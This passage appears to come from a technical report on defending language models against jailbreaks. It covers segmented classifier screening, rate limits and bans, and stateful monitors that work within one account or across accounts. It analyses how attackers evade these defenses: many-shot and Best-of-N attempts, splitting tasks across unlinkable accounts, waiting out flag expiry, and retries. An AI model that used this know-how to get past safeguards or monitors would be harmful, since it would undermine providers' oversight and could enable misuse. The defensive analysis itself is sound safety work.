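Chen and colleagues' most effective remedy was to divide the prompt into segments of 64 to 512 words and run the classifier on each one. A harmful passage then makes up a large part of at least one segment, however long the prompt is. If the classifier flags any segment, the system flags the whole prompt. The system checks the undivided prompt first, so it still catches any harm the classifier would have detected without the division.

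Across six classifiers, segment screening raised the average share of many-shot attacks caught from 74% to 100%. For harmful requests hidden in long harmless text, it raised the share from 65% to 81%. Each classifier caught all 320 many-shot prompts it judged, but its true miss rate could still be about 0.9%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 28 times as many different prompts to get one past the classifier as without segment screening. However, the prompts were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker could look for ones that work against segments.

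Legitimate users are more likely to have a long prompt wrongly flagged, because each segment is another chance for a false alarm. A prompt of 32,768 words has 128 segments of 256 words. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, independently of each other, the system would wrongly flag 12% of harmless prompts of this length. If it wrongly flags 1% of segments, the system would wrongly flag 72% of these prompts. Keeping the rate per prompt at 0.1% would require fewer than one false alarm in about 128,000 segments. The share of prompts wrongly flagged would be lower if errors cluster in certain documents, as they probably do.

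The experiment probably understates this problem. Chen and colleagues used as filler only Wikipedia passages that none of a group of classifiers had flagged, but a real document still contains passages that would be flagged. The two attack tests also included no harmless prompts. A smaller test with conversations, computer code and Chinese text as filler is somewhat reassuring, because segment screening improved a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms by 12 to 24 points.

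Segment screening can also miss harm that is spread across segments. The fragmented requests that got past Anthropic's original input classifier are an example, since each piece may look innocent by itself. Overlapping segments would help if a boundary cut a harmful sentence in two, but not if the pieces were thousands of words apart. The whole-prompt check could in principle connect the pieces, but dilution makes it less reliable as the prompt gets longer.

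Chen and colleagues' other method keeps the prompt in one piece. They identified the attention components that concentrate most consistently on harmful passages, at most 10% of the total, and adjusted them to focus more sharply. This took little more computation than running the classifier normally, whereas segment screening required processing more text. But it was less effective, with an average improvement of 13 points over five tests, compared with 22 for segment screening. On many-shot attacks, it raised detection only from 74% to 80%.

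An output classifier doesn't have to read the long prompt, but answers can be long too, especially when a model writes out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues hid harmful answers in up to 16,000 words of filler and found that the same classifiers missed many of them, so a provider may need to screen long answers in segments as well.

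## Rate limits and account-level enforcement

The defenses described so far judge one request or one conversation at a time. A provider can also set rules for a whole account:

- A flat limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can send in a given period, whatever they contain.
- A flag-triggered limit slows an account down after a classifier has flagged some of its requests.
- A ban closes an account after it has collected a certain number of flags.

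Flag-triggered limits and bans are simple forms of stateful monitoring, which means judging a request together with earlier ones. The three rules affect how long an attack takes and how many accounts it uses. They don't change how the model or its filters respond to a particular request, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds stays the same.

### What a flat limit changes

With a limit of 100 requests per account per day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account and one day on 100 accounts. The attacker's chance of at least one success is the same either way.

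Even with this limit, an attacker with one typical question for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had about a 41% chance of getting an answer on the first day, at the success rates in the original Best-of-N experiments. The limit helps more against requests that take many attempts, because it gives the provider weeks to notice the attack and retrain its classifiers.

Business customers can send requests much faster than this. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list the API limits shown in the table below. OpenAI's figures are for its Build usage tier. The last two columns estimate how long two attacks would take on one account. One is 10,000 short attempts, each with 50 tokens of input and 200 of output. The other is 274 many-shot prompts of 34,000 tokens each, roughly the size of the combined attack that Hughes and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

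| Model | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | 10,000 short attempts | 274 long attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.x | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | 20 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5,000 | 1 million | 2.5 minutes | 9 minutes |

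These times are calculated from the published limits, not measured in tests, and assume the attacker can use the full limit from the first minute. With only the request limit, an attacker could send 274 prompts in seconds, so token limits account for nearly all of the delay in many-shot attacks.

OpenAI's limits are high because they apply to each organization and project rather than to each user, and a single organization may run an app with thousands of customers. A limit of 100 requests a day would make such an app impossible to operate. OpenAI says the limits are meant to provide fair and reliable access.

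Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the low starting limits for new organizations as part of how the company prevents fraud and abuse. These limits rise automatically as an organization builds up a history of use. An attacker who switches to a new account therefore starts again at a lower limit, so a ban sets them back somewhat more than having to register again would on its own.

### Slowing down flagged accounts

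A flag-triggered limit can be much stricter than a flat one because it mostly affects accounts that look suspicious. Suppose a classifier flags half of an attacker's failed attempts and 0.05% of a harmless user's requests (about the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers), and each flag pauses the account for an hour.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would draw about 345 flags, and the resulting pauses would total two weeks. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests a month would lose about half an hour a month on average.

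The provider could also double the pause after each flag, starting at one minute. Five flags would lock a user out for 31 minutes in total, and 20 flags for about two years. An attacker would typically reach 20 flags after 40 attempts, with a 4% chance of having succeeded by then. The doubling pause is therefore almost as effective as a ban against a persistent attacker, but a user who is wrongly flagged a few times keeps the account. Under either measure, the attacker can continue on another account.

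### How many accounts a ban costs an attacker

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that a failed attempt draws a flag, and s the number of flags at which the provider closes the account. Each attempt has one of three results:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and draws a flag, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails without a flag, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker can simply try again.

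Unflagged failures use up time but bring the account no closer to success or closure, so they drop out of the calculation. Among the remaining results, the share that are flagged failures is (1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d). The account closes before any success only if the attacker gets s of these in a row. The chance of success before closure is therefore

1 − [(1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d)]^s

With p = 0.001, d = 0.5 and s = 5, an account has about a 1% chance of success before it is banned. Each account lasts for about 10 attempts, and the attacker needs about 69 accounts for even odds of success. That makes 690 attempts in total, about the same as without bans. A ban doesn't make any attempt less likely to succeed, so it hardly changes how many attempts the attacker needs, but it does force the attacker to spread them over more accounts.

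When p is small, the chance of success on each account is roughly s · p/d, so the number of accounts an attacker needs rises in proportion to how often the classifier flags failed attempts. The table shows this for p = 0.001 and a ban at the fifth flag.

| Share of failed attempts flagged | Attempts per account | Chance of success per account | Accounts for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 38% | 1 or 2 |
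| 10% | 49 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0% | 69 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.6% | 125 |

If the classifier rarely flags the attacker's failures, the ban is nearly useless. Bans also do less against someone who already has a technique that works. If half of all attempts succeed and the classifier flags half of the failures, an attacker will get an average of 10 answers from each account before the fifth flag. Getting 100 answers would take about 10 accounts, whereas the attacker in the earlier example needed 69 for even odds of a single answer. This assumes that the classifier never flags successful attempts. If it flagged some of them afterward, the accounts would be closed sooner, but the attacker would keep the answers.

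The calculation also assumes that flags never expire. If they expired after 30 days, an attacker who could tell which requests were flagged could avoid a ban by stopping after the fourth flag each month. That would allow about eight attempts a month, so 690 attempts on one account would take about seven years.

### How often harmless users reach the threshold

If the false positive rate is 0.05% per request, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests a month will get an average of 0.5 flags. If the errors are independent, about 1.7 in 10,000 such users will get five or more flags in a month. The next table compares thresholds, with p = 0.001 and d = 0.5 for the attacker as before.

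| Flags before a ban | Accounts an attacker needs for even odds | Harmless users banned each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 347 | 39% |
| 3 | 116 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 69 | 0.017% |
| 10 | 35 | Less than one in a billion |

Raising the threshold from one flag to five means an attacker needs only a fifth as many accounts, but it cuts wrongful bans by a factor of more than 2,000. On these assumptions, a provider loses little by waiting for several flags.

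The provider also has to let old flags expire, because a harmless user would average six flags over a year, and 71% of such users would collect at least five. A threshold based on the percentage of requests flagged would avoid this problem, but an attacker could stay below it by mixing in harmless requests.

In practice, errors cluster among people who keep asking about sensitive subjects, such as biologists and security staff. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests from one user in a hundred and 0.04% of requests from everyone else. The average is still about 0.05%, but about 98 users in 10,000 reach five flags in a month, compared with 1.7 if errors were spread evenly. Nearly all of them belong to the small group, and 97% of that group lose their accounts.

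If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and the provider bans every attacker, 37% of bans are correct when false positives are independent, but only about 1% are correct when they cluster as in the example. A provider that knows only its average false positive rate can't tell these cases apart. It would have to measure how flags are spread across users, or have someone review each account before closing it.

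### An attack on accounts that were exempt from bans

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans. A standard account could probably have sent far fewer queries, since the institute notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban.

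Flat limits might not have delayed this attack much. At 4,000 requests a minute, an account could send 660,000 queries in less than three hours if it stayed within the token limits, whereas sending them at 100 a day would take 18 years.

Banning accounts could have raised the cost much more. If the classifier flagged half of the queries and the provider closed each account at its fifth flag, the attacker would need about 66,000 accounts for the first attack and 80,000 for the second. If the classifier flagged only 1%, the attacker would need about 1,300 and 1,600. Both flag rates are assumptions. Even at $1 per account, 66,000 accounts would cost 200 times as much as the queries.

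UK AISI recommends that providers supplement defenses that judge each interaction separately with batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It gives bans after repeated flags as one example.

### Stateful detection began with image classifiers

Computer security researchers developed stateful detection for systems that recognize images. An attacker can sometimes make such a system label a dog as a truck by changing the image so slightly that a person barely notices. An attacker without access to the system's internals typically finds such a change by submitting thousands of nearly identical images and observing how the labels change. Any one of these images may look harmless, but a sequence of so many similar ones is unusual.

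Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the sequence instead of the individual image. Their defense works in four steps:

1. It converts each image a user submits into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar images similar lists.
2. It stores these lists for a limited time.
3. It calculates the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar ones from the same user.
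4. If that distance is below a threshold, it flags the image, and the provider can close the account.

The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of a random stream of ordinary images. They counted how many times the defense detected an attack before it succeeded. If each detection closes an account, this is also the number of accounts the attacker needs.

The Boundary Attack, a standard method, took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections. Another method, NES, took about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. In both cases, the defense detected the attack about once every 51 queries, which is nearly as fast as it could, since it needs 50 earlier images for comparison.

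Chen, Carlini and Wagner also designed attacks to evade their own defense by altering the images so that successive queries looked less alike. The most successful of these triggered 97 detections on average and succeeded 76% of the time. Another triggered 82 but succeeded only 14% of the time, even though its goal was easier. Evasion reduced the number of detections, but none of the attacks they tried avoided detection entirely.

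They also considered an attacker who knew exactly when the next query would trigger a detection and waited for the stored history to expire. If the provider kept each query for 100 hours, the best attack would take more than a year on one account. If the provider instead kept a user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones with random images. At Google's prices at the time, sending those extra images would raise the cost of one altered image from about $20 to about $1,500.

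An immediate ban can reveal which query triggered it, and an attacker could use this to learn how the detector works. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore suggested closing accounts only when they reach certain query counts. In one version, attackers could make up to 10% more queries before a ban, so the best attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97.

Their defense could not detect an attack that someone had developed on another system and used only once. A jailbreak copied from the internet presents the same problem for a language model, because it may need only one attempt. The defense also compared each user's queries only with that user's history, so an attacker could continue on a new account after a ban.

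*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) counters attackers who use several accounts by comparing every query with recent queries from all users. It reduces each image to a small set of codes so that it can quickly find similar images among millions. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying. Under the same conditions, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the earlier defense, which flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack because it cleared a user's history after each detection.

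*Blacklight*'s results also depend on harmless users rarely sending nearly identical images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out that a surveillance camera does this all the time. They add a second check for whether each query seems to depend on the system's earlier answers, as it does when an attacker is searching for a weakness. They also describe attacks that get past *Blacklight*.

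### From similar prompts to harmful histories

Best-of-N jailbreaking produces the kind of sequence these systems are designed to detect, because every attempt is a scrambled version of the same request. A provider could compare prompts after correcting their spelling and capitalization. But harmless software also sends many similar prompts. For example, a shop might use the same instructions to sort 10,000 customer reviews. Similarity would be better evidence of an attack if a classifier had also flagged some of the prompts.

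Checking for similar prompts is little help when an attacker splits a harmful task into different questions that each look innocent. Before an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the perpetrator asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which no classifier could reasonably flag in isolation.

Bans based on flag counts also fail here. If an attacker needs 12 questions and each has a 5% chance of drawing a flag, the account will reach five flags only about twice in 10,000 cases. The harmless user in the earlier example has about the same chance of being wrongly banned in a given month, so the flag count barely distinguishes the two users.

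*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this kind of attack. It assumes the attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that has safeguards. The weak model splits the task into questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers.

Many existing tests were too easy to show whether the strong model had helped, or contained questions that models would answer anyway. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to make them harder and more clearly harmful. They kept a question only if it met three conditions:

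- Several strong models with few safeguards agreed on the answer.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer it.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five tries.

About 1% of the questions passed, leaving 50 on biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity. The researchers then tested several attacks on the biology questions, making up to 12 calls to the strong model for each one.

GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it usually refused. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, while splitting the questions raised it to 45.3%. Using a weak model trained to split questions better raised it to 50.6%. Guessing among four choices would give about 25%, so the attacker's gain was substantial, but about half of the answers were still wrong. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting did no better than the best conventional jailbreak.

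The gain also depends on what the attacker could do without the strong model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% both by itself and with help from GPT-5. Detecting this kind of attack therefore matters most when the provider's model can supply information that freely available models can't.

### Detecting a harmful user

Brown and colleagues next tested whether a classifier could detect these attacks from individual prompts. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these AUCs to 0.89 and 0.76.

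The researchers then tried to identify harmful users from their histories. One simple method gives a classifier the user's most recent prompts, but an attacker can displace the harmful ones by sending enough harmless ones afterward. Their defense instead keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old. A language model reads these prompts together and decides whether to block the user.

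In simulations of users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts, the AUC rose from 0.71 for individual prompts to 0.86 for users when Llama 3 70B was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard. The larger model was probably better at connecting prompts that looked innocent separately.

Most flags were still wrong. The researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of harmful cases and diluted the harmful prompts with increasing amounts of harmless text:

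| Harmful share of an attacker's prompts | Correct flags, judging single prompts | Correct flags, judging the stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Less than 0.1% | 17% |

Keeping the most suspicious prompts made the defense much more resistant to dilution. But 81% to 87% of the flags for the stored prompts were wrong, so if a provider automatically banned everyone it flagged in a test like this one, about that share of the bans would be mistakes. The paper calls this figure a false positive rate, but it is a share of all flags. The share of harmless users flagged could be much lower.

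The harmless prompts in this test also came from questions about hazardous knowledge that models would answer, so the simulated harmless users resembled biologists and security researchers more than the general public. A provider would probably get better results across all its users, but wrongful bans would hurt biologists and security researchers most.

The defense also requires the provider to link all of an attacker's prompts to one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could switch between accounts, but argue that switching takes effort and may look suspicious. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

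### Bans and appeals in practice

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists three reasons for bans: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and other violations of its terms of service. The company also warns users when it believes their prompts violate the usage policy. It warns API customers based on thresholds of violations across the whole account, so an app developer could receive a warning because of what a few users typed.

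Anthropic's account bans have risen sharply. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counts 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition counts 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition counts 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many bans involved jailbreaks. The increase could reflect more users, more abuse, stricter enforcement or people registering accounts in bulk.

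Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans in the same period. Neither percentage reliably estimates how many bans were wrong. People who appeal are more likely to have a good case than those who don't, because someone who has registered 69 accounts to attack a model, for example, has little reason to appeal. But some people with a good case never appeal either.

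To appeal a ban, a user has to log in to the account and fill out a form. If Anthropic has paused an entire organization because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can request a review. The company warns that its responses currently take longer than usual because of a recent product launch and more email. Harmless users who are banned or paused by mistake therefore have no access while they wait for a decision.

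Enforcement based on past behavior also requires the provider to keep records of that behavior. Keeping a longer history makes it harder for an attacker to wait until old flags expire, but requires storing more private conversations. Chen, Carlini and Wagner reduced this problem by storing lists of numbers instead of the original images, and Li and colleagues proposed deleting stored queries every day or two. A defense like Brown and colleagues' can't do the same as easily, because its judge has to read the text of old prompts. Anthropic lets banned users delete their accounts and export their data, but may restrict the export depending on the violation.

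## Monitoring across accounts and the problem of identity

A ban closes an account, but the person behind it can open another. In the earlier example, with a ban at the fifth flag, an attacker needed about 69 accounts for a 50% chance of getting one answer. Accounts are unlinkable identities when one person runs them but the provider has no reliable way to connect them. If the 69 accounts are unlinkable and free, the ban adds little more than the work of registering them.

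*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines decomposition as splitting a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. Spreading the pieces across several accounts makes decomposition harder to detect, because no single account's history contains them all.

When all the pieces of an attack are on one account, keeping a record of them makes the attack much easier to detect. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that keeps a set of checklists for each user, each listing the components of a harmful project, such as the parts of a phishing kit. After each session, a language model ticks off any component that the session produced. The ticks are permanent, so harmless sessions in between don't dilute them, and the system flags a user who has collected enough components from any one list. In 336 test scenarios, it caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with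 44.6% when the same model judged each session separately.

Experts must list the components in advance, and an attacker with several accounts would spread them across several short lists instead of one long one. Isak and Dressman assumed that attackers would use a single account and left the use of several accounts to future work.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor that works without information about which accounts belong to the same attacker. Davis Brown also led the 2025 work on detecting harmful users, which relied on each attacker keeping one account.

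The team first built a test attack in which a weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, supervises several copies of GPT-5.2, each with a fresh conversation and only part of the task. The weaker model solved none of ten hard hacking exercises alone, but 37% to 40% as a supervisor. A standard monitor, which scores each conversation separately, caught this attack only about 20% of the time, though it caught nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation.

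The new monitor processes each request in six steps:

1. It scores the request. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1. A standard monitor stops here.
2. It embeds the conversation, which means converting it into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. It assigns the conversation to a cluster by comparing the list with the center of each existing cluster. If none is similar enough, it starts a new one.
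4. It stores the conversation and its score in the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
5. It decides whether to escalate. It does so if the request's own score is high, though too low for an outright refusal, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold. Several mildly suspicious conversations from different accounts can therefore trigger a review.
6. If it escalates, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster, and allows or refuses it. The instructions tell this model to treat matching evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one.

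Clusters keep the monitor fast enough to run before each answer. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 clusters, for example, the monitor would make 1,000 comparisons per request instead of 100,000. Brown and colleagues report a negligible added delay for about 99% of traffic. The remaining requests take noticeably longer, mainly because they wait for the review in the last step.

### Results in simulated traffic

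The researchers hid 50 attacks among recordings of coding and web agents doing harmless work. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's requests. They measured the false positive rate per conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
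| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 times more harmless traffic, the share of attacks that escaped fell from 45% to about 34%. An attacker who had to start over after every detection would need about a third more attacks to get one through. The gain is modest, but the monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At a stricter setting, it caught 85.0% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

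These false positive rates are high. At 1.47%, a user with 100 harmless conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one refusal, if errors were independent. The rate might be lower for the general public, because much of the harmless traffic was programming work and the monitor's rules were deliberately strict about anything resembling an exploit.

But the traffic was simulated, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the false positive rates differ between the two traffic ratios.

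### Traces of repeated jailbreak attempts

Six red-teamers then made more than 100,000 attacks on the monitor over two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and cluster assignments. The attacks exposed two problems. Related requests sometimes landed in neighboring clusters, which delayed a review, and ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The team changed the design to address both.

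The team had designed the monitor for split tasks, but in the exercise it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too. People refining a jailbreak reused variants of it even after they switched user IDs, so the reviewing model received several versions of the same attempt. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

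The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Monitoring with no account information

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the provider has no reliable account information at all. Their system compares each request with stored requests from everyone, using two embedding models:

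- One measures ordinary similarity. If a request nearly repeats an earlier one, the system repeats its earlier decision. This keeps common harmless requests from triggering the detector just because many people send them.
- The other has learned to place pieces of the same harmful project close together, even when they have little in common on the surface. If a new request is close enough to any stored one by this measure, the system blocks it.

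In tests, the system caught more than 76% of harmful projects that it had not encountered in training, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. A project counted as caught if the system blocked any piece of it. The first piece gets through because there is nothing to compare it with. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker would typically have one or two answers by then.

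Sun and colleagues also ran an automated attack that kept trying new pieces. It succeeded 99% of the time without the defense and 9% with it. Attackers who knew how the system worked raised the success rate to at most 18%. Allowing more attempts made no meaningful difference, because the system also stores failed attempts, and each one makes the next easier to recognize. A success rate that stays flat as attempts increase would be a major improvement over a defense that only slows an attacker down.

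The system is fast but needs a lot of memory. It handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and one of its processors could store about 6 million requests. At full speed, that memory would fill in about an hour. The researchers reduced the problem by merging similar old entries, and the system stayed effective when it kept one entry for every four requests. As with the image detectors, an attacker could still outlast the stored history, because the researchers rule out keeping user data indefinitely, partly on privacy grounds.

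If errors were independent, a block rate of 0.2% per request would also give someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests an 86% chance of being blocked at least once. The harmless test requests came from general collections of instructions, so few of them would have asked for the same pieces as an attacker. Harmless users who do ask for those pieces are the hardest case for any monitor of this kind.

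### What the provider can't see

Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, studied that case with another team. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, asked what even an ideal monitor could achieve. Their argument starts from three premises:

- The service would refuse the whole task but answer each piece, and other people request the same pieces for ordinary reasons.
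- The provider has the text of every past and present request, its own earlier decisions, and any links between accounts that it can infer from logins, timing or network routing. The ideal monitor also knows exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task.
- The provider can't observe who combines the answers, because this happens outside its service.

Suppose three accounts each request a different piece of a harmful task. If one person runs all three accounts, that person can now complete the task, but if three strangers run them, none of them can. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on those records will treat the two cases the same way. Analyzing the model's answers or internal activations doesn't help, because the service computes them from the same requests.

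### When the attacker has one try

A monitor can stop a task by blocking any one of the pieces it requires. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest harmless people request. Suppose ten harmless people request that piece, the attacker requests it too, and nothing distinguishes the eleven requests. The monitor has to refuse all eleven to be sure of stopping the attacker. If it refuses all of them half the time, it halves both the attacker's chance and the harm to the others. The lowest achievable attack success rate is therefore

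1 − B/D

B is the number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks on average, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the researchers' data, D is 1,998 of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. If the provider blocks only 1% of harmless requests, about 114, attacks still succeed at least 94% of the time.

The trade-off improves when account histories help distinguish attackers from harmless users. If harmless users request a piece of a task from established accounts and the attacker requests it from a new account, the monitor can refuse it only to new accounts. In the most favorable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every task while refusing 0.8% of harmless requests. In randomly generated arrangements between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% when refusals of harmless requests were capped at 1%.

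### How retries remove the advantage

The calculation changes if an attacker can retry a blocked piece. Let r be the chance that one try at a piece gets through. With R tries at each of n pieces, the chance of getting them all is

[1 − (1 − r)^R]^n

With four pieces and r = 30%, an attacker succeeds 0.8% of the time with one try per piece and 89% of the time with ten.

The attacker also learns from every response whether a request got through. In the researchers' simulations, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while a simple learning program that received only allow-or-block decisions reached 99.4%. The provider gets no comparable feedback, because refusing a request doesn't reveal whether its sender was an attacker.

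A monitor can withstand any number of tries only if it keeps r at zero for at least one necessary piece. It must then refuse that piece every time, even to harmless people it can't distinguish from the attacker. With a 1% cap in the favorable arrangement with established accounts, the attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two tries and 92% of the time with sixteen.

Part of this decline depends on how the provider measures the monitor's effect on harmless people. They retry too, so if the monitor keeps refusing them, wrongful refusals per person increase. If the provider instead counts the harmless people who never get an answer, the best achievable trade-off in the researchers' model doesn't worsen with more tries. A provider could reasonably prefer this measure, but it would have to accept that some harmless people never get help with certain requests.

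### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on synthetic hacking-related programming tasks. Each task met these conditions: two models refused the whole task, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, a protected service answered each piece separately, and the combined answers passed automated tests.

The main set has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces. The researchers also generated 11,393 harmless "matched requests" for the same pieces. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows results on 21 tasks set aside for testing, when the attacker had one try.

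| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier based on words and letter sequences | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, scoring each request alone | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
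| Judge that also reads descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a log of what each request asks for | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Program that matches requests to the 365 known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request contributes | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

Only the judge with a running summary stopped any attacks while staying within both caps, and it stopped 2.4% of them. The policy with exact knowledge stopped every attack, but it combined all users' answers in one tally and so treated unrelated users as a single attacker. With a separate tally for each account, the policy blocked no matched requests and stopped no attacks that used new accounts.

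They also tested 11 groups of tasks that the defenses had not encountered. With about 12 matched requests for each attack request, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on one try and all of them on two. With only one matched request per attack request, two policies held the success rate to 40% and 65% on one try, but the rates rose to 84% and 100% with five. Decomposition is therefore easier to stop when few people need the same pieces for harmless purposes, as may be true of some specialized weapons knowledge.

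The results for individual monitors are less reliable than the general limit. All four policies that used a language model as judge relied on one with only 2 billion parameters, whereas Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. The adapted version of TwinGate processed only the first 64 tokens of much longer requests, although a corrected version also stopped nothing within the caps. Stronger monitors could probably do somewhat better than the table suggests, but even exact knowledge of each request didn't solve the problem.

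The 1% cap is also stricter than it may appear. In one of the simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all harmless requests. That is less than the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers. A provider might accept this, but the refusals would fall on a small group of users who need that kind of help.

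### How far the limit applies to repeated jailbreaks

The limit on decomposition depends on each attack request looking like a harmless one. Sun and colleagues compared the share of attack requests that a policy blocked with the share of matched harmless requests it blocked. Across 1,381 settings, the median ratio of the first share to the second was 1.03, so the policies typically blocked attack requests only slightly more often than harmless ones.

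Best-of-N jailbreaking is different because every attempt contains the harmful request. The Llama version of Armstrong and colleagues' filter was about 250 times as likely to block a successful scrambled prompt as an ordinary one. This ratio overstates the filter's advantage because the ordinary prompts were not close matches for the harmful ones. Still, a filter can clearly reduce the chance of success per attempt while refusing a much smaller share of harmless requests, and it works the same way whether the attempts come from one account or many.

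The argument about retries also applies to someone refining a jailbreak, since allow-or-block decisions help them choose what to try next. Filters can make this search take much longer, but bans can't help much if new accounts are free and can't be linked to old ones.

Grouping similar requests across accounts can partly replace bans. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats high similarity among refused prompts as a strong sign that someone is refining a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker spreads 690 attempts over 690 accounts, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a classifier flags half of the failures. No account gets more than one flag, but a monitor that groups similar requests would find about 345 flags in one cluster.

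If the provider refused everything in the cluster after 20 flags, the attacker would have a 4% chance of success however many accounts they used, the same as someone who collected 20 flags on one account. To reach a 50% chance, they would need about 17 versions of the request that were different enough to form separate clusters.

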